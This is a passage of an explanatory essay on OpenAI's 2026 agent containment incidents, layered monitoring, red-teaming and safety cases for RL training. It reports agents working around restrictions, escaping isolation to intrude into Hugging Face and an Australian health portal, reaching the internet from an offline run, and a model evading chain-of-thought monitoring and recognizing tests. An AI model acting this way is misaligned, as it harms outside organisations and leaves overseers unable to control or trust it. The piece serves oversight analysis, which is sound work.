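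The same article describes a more promising feature. The first layer of monitoring looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to a second layer, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the first did not flag. If the first layer misses some behaviour *k* separate times, the chance that at least one instance lands in the sample is:

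1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that the sample includes at least one instance is 51 per cent for 14 instances and 95 per cent for 59. The sample is likely to include a repeated habit, such as agents leaving one another notes, but would probably miss a single decisive act. When the sample does include an instance, the second layer must also recognize it.

### Found by testing or by incident

OpenAI learned about some of its agents' limits without harming anyone, but learned about others only from incidents that affected outsiders.

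| What OpenAI learned | How it learned this | Known effect outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A long-running model would work around its restrictions | Monitored internal use | Unauthorized post on a public site |
| Agents that OpenAI had isolated could combine to break out | Intrusion at Hugging Face | Credentials and private data taken |
| An agent had entered an Australian health services portal | Review of old activity | Access to private files |
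| A training run intended to be offline could reach the internet | Monitoring of the run | Queries to a public chatbot |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Internal tests before release | None reported |
| Containment had further weaknesses | Deliberate attacks by OpenAI's own models | None reported |

The Australian case had the slowest feedback. An agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines entered the portal without authorization on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The authorities said no personal data had been accessed. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organizations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and that its review will take months. The number of known incidents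 may therefore rise even if the agents now behave better.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of testing working. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. In November, OpenAI cited it as a model it had held back to have more time to meet its safety standards. The release rule OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o withdrawal was meant to work this way. OpenAI did not halt all releases, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

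OpenAI also increased its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes using the company's strongest models for this. The findings included the same kinds of failure as the July incidents: escapes from isolated machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

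Anthropic made similar changes in 2026. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company tightened its rules for evaluations, paused some tests that gave models internet access, and delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security. Like OpenAI, Anthropic says that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk. Rules for testing models now have to treat the tests themselves as dangerous, and both companies adopted such rules well after they began running the tests.

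### Small steps and other people's systems

OpenAI defends its approach as iterative deployment. It argues that because no set of tests can anticipate everything, a developer should give a model limited access, watch it, and pause when something goes wrong. This is very close to Dekker's advice to use unruly technology as a tool for discovery. With the long-running model, for example, OpenAI limited who could use it, noticed new failures, withdrew access and turned the failures into tests. A developer that waited for a complete theory of how agents behave would learn much less about them.

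The later incidents also offer some support for this view. Each one led to a more specific rule, and OpenAI detected the September escape far sooner than the July one. It was also willing to accept setbacks, including delays to its most important training runs.

But a small step, by Dekker's standard, is easy to reverse, and an agent's actions outside the company often aren't. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's unauthorized post on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Although the escape seems to have harmed no one and the method in the post was useful, OpenAI could not undo it.

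The people at Hugging Face who dealt with the intrusion had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They had to find the intruder, revoke credentials and investigate. They did the first part of this work without help from OpenAI, which did not know that its agents were responsible. When a developer runs what Wynne called a real-time experiment and keeps the records, outsiders learn about their part in it only when the developer tells them.

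Dekker's description therefore fits OpenAI's monitored internal use much better than its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI could have observed the agents' reasoning during the tests but did not, so it learned from the incident something it could have learned with less harm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have warned its security team more than a day before the breach. The red-teaming since then is the kind of discovery Dekker recommends, provided the test environment really is closed.

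### A safety case for a model in training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to AI and proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

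OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding cheating, attack their own containment using copies of the model saved during training, keep records that nobody can alter, and automatically pause a run after a serious alert. The guidelines cover RL training but not deployment.

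A safety case for a finished product covers one version in one use. A model in training changes continually, so its safety case has to show that continuing to train it will be safe until the next review, when the model will be different and probably more capable. The evidence comes from earlier versions, and some of it will be out of date before then.

Testing alone can't supply enough evidence. By the 3/*n* formula, a developer would need three million trials without an escape to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an escape is below one in a million per attempt. For a run of a million attempts, the testing would be three times as long as the run, and the model would have to stay the same throughout. Deliberate attacks give more information per trial than ordinary tasks do, but the developer still has to assume that the attackers are at least as good at finding gaps as the model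 will become.

The safety case must therefore rest partly on how engineers have built the environment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Like Waymo's freeway ban, this limits the harm whatever the model tries to do, but someone has to keep checking that the restriction works. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's report on the September incident: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

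A safety case that relies on both containment and monitoring has to show that they fail independently. Suppose containment fails in one run in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in 20. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run in 2,000. But if the escapes that engineers fail to foresee are also hard for monitors to recognize, monitoring might miss half of them, which would raise the rate to one run in 200. Events in September gave reason to worry about this. People who believe that a model cannot reach the internet are inclined to interpret an alert as a failed attempt, so one mistaken belief can weaken both layers.

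A useful case would also name a measurement that should stop the run before anyone is harmed. OpenAI identified one in hindsight, when it saw that probing and unauthorized messages had become more common during training. A developer could set limits on these rates in advance, much as an airline limits end play in a jackscrew. But training can make a measurement less reliable. If the program that scores the model also reads its chain of thought and penalizes bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down. OpenAI therefore advises in its guidelines that automated graders should not see the chain of thought.

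Chain-of-thought monitoring may be getting less reliable. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which says that in some tests the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A safety case that relied on the older model's monitoring results would have to be revised for the new one, even if the monitoring software stayed the same.

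A model that recognizes a test may look less safe than it is. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes OpenAI research, published in December, in which the models that reasoned most about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. This is reassuring about those warnings, but it also means a developer can't assume it knows whether its tests overstate or understate a model's safety.

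Outsiders have begun to examine parts of the argument. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. One of them, METR, will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest RL run so far. Another, Apollo Research, will assess claims of the kind found in a safety case, such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

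thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but objects that the access falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. He adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a serious omission, because a safety case describes what staff will do after an alert as well as what the software will do. In September the rule for serious alerts allowed half an hour, and the run went on for two and a half.
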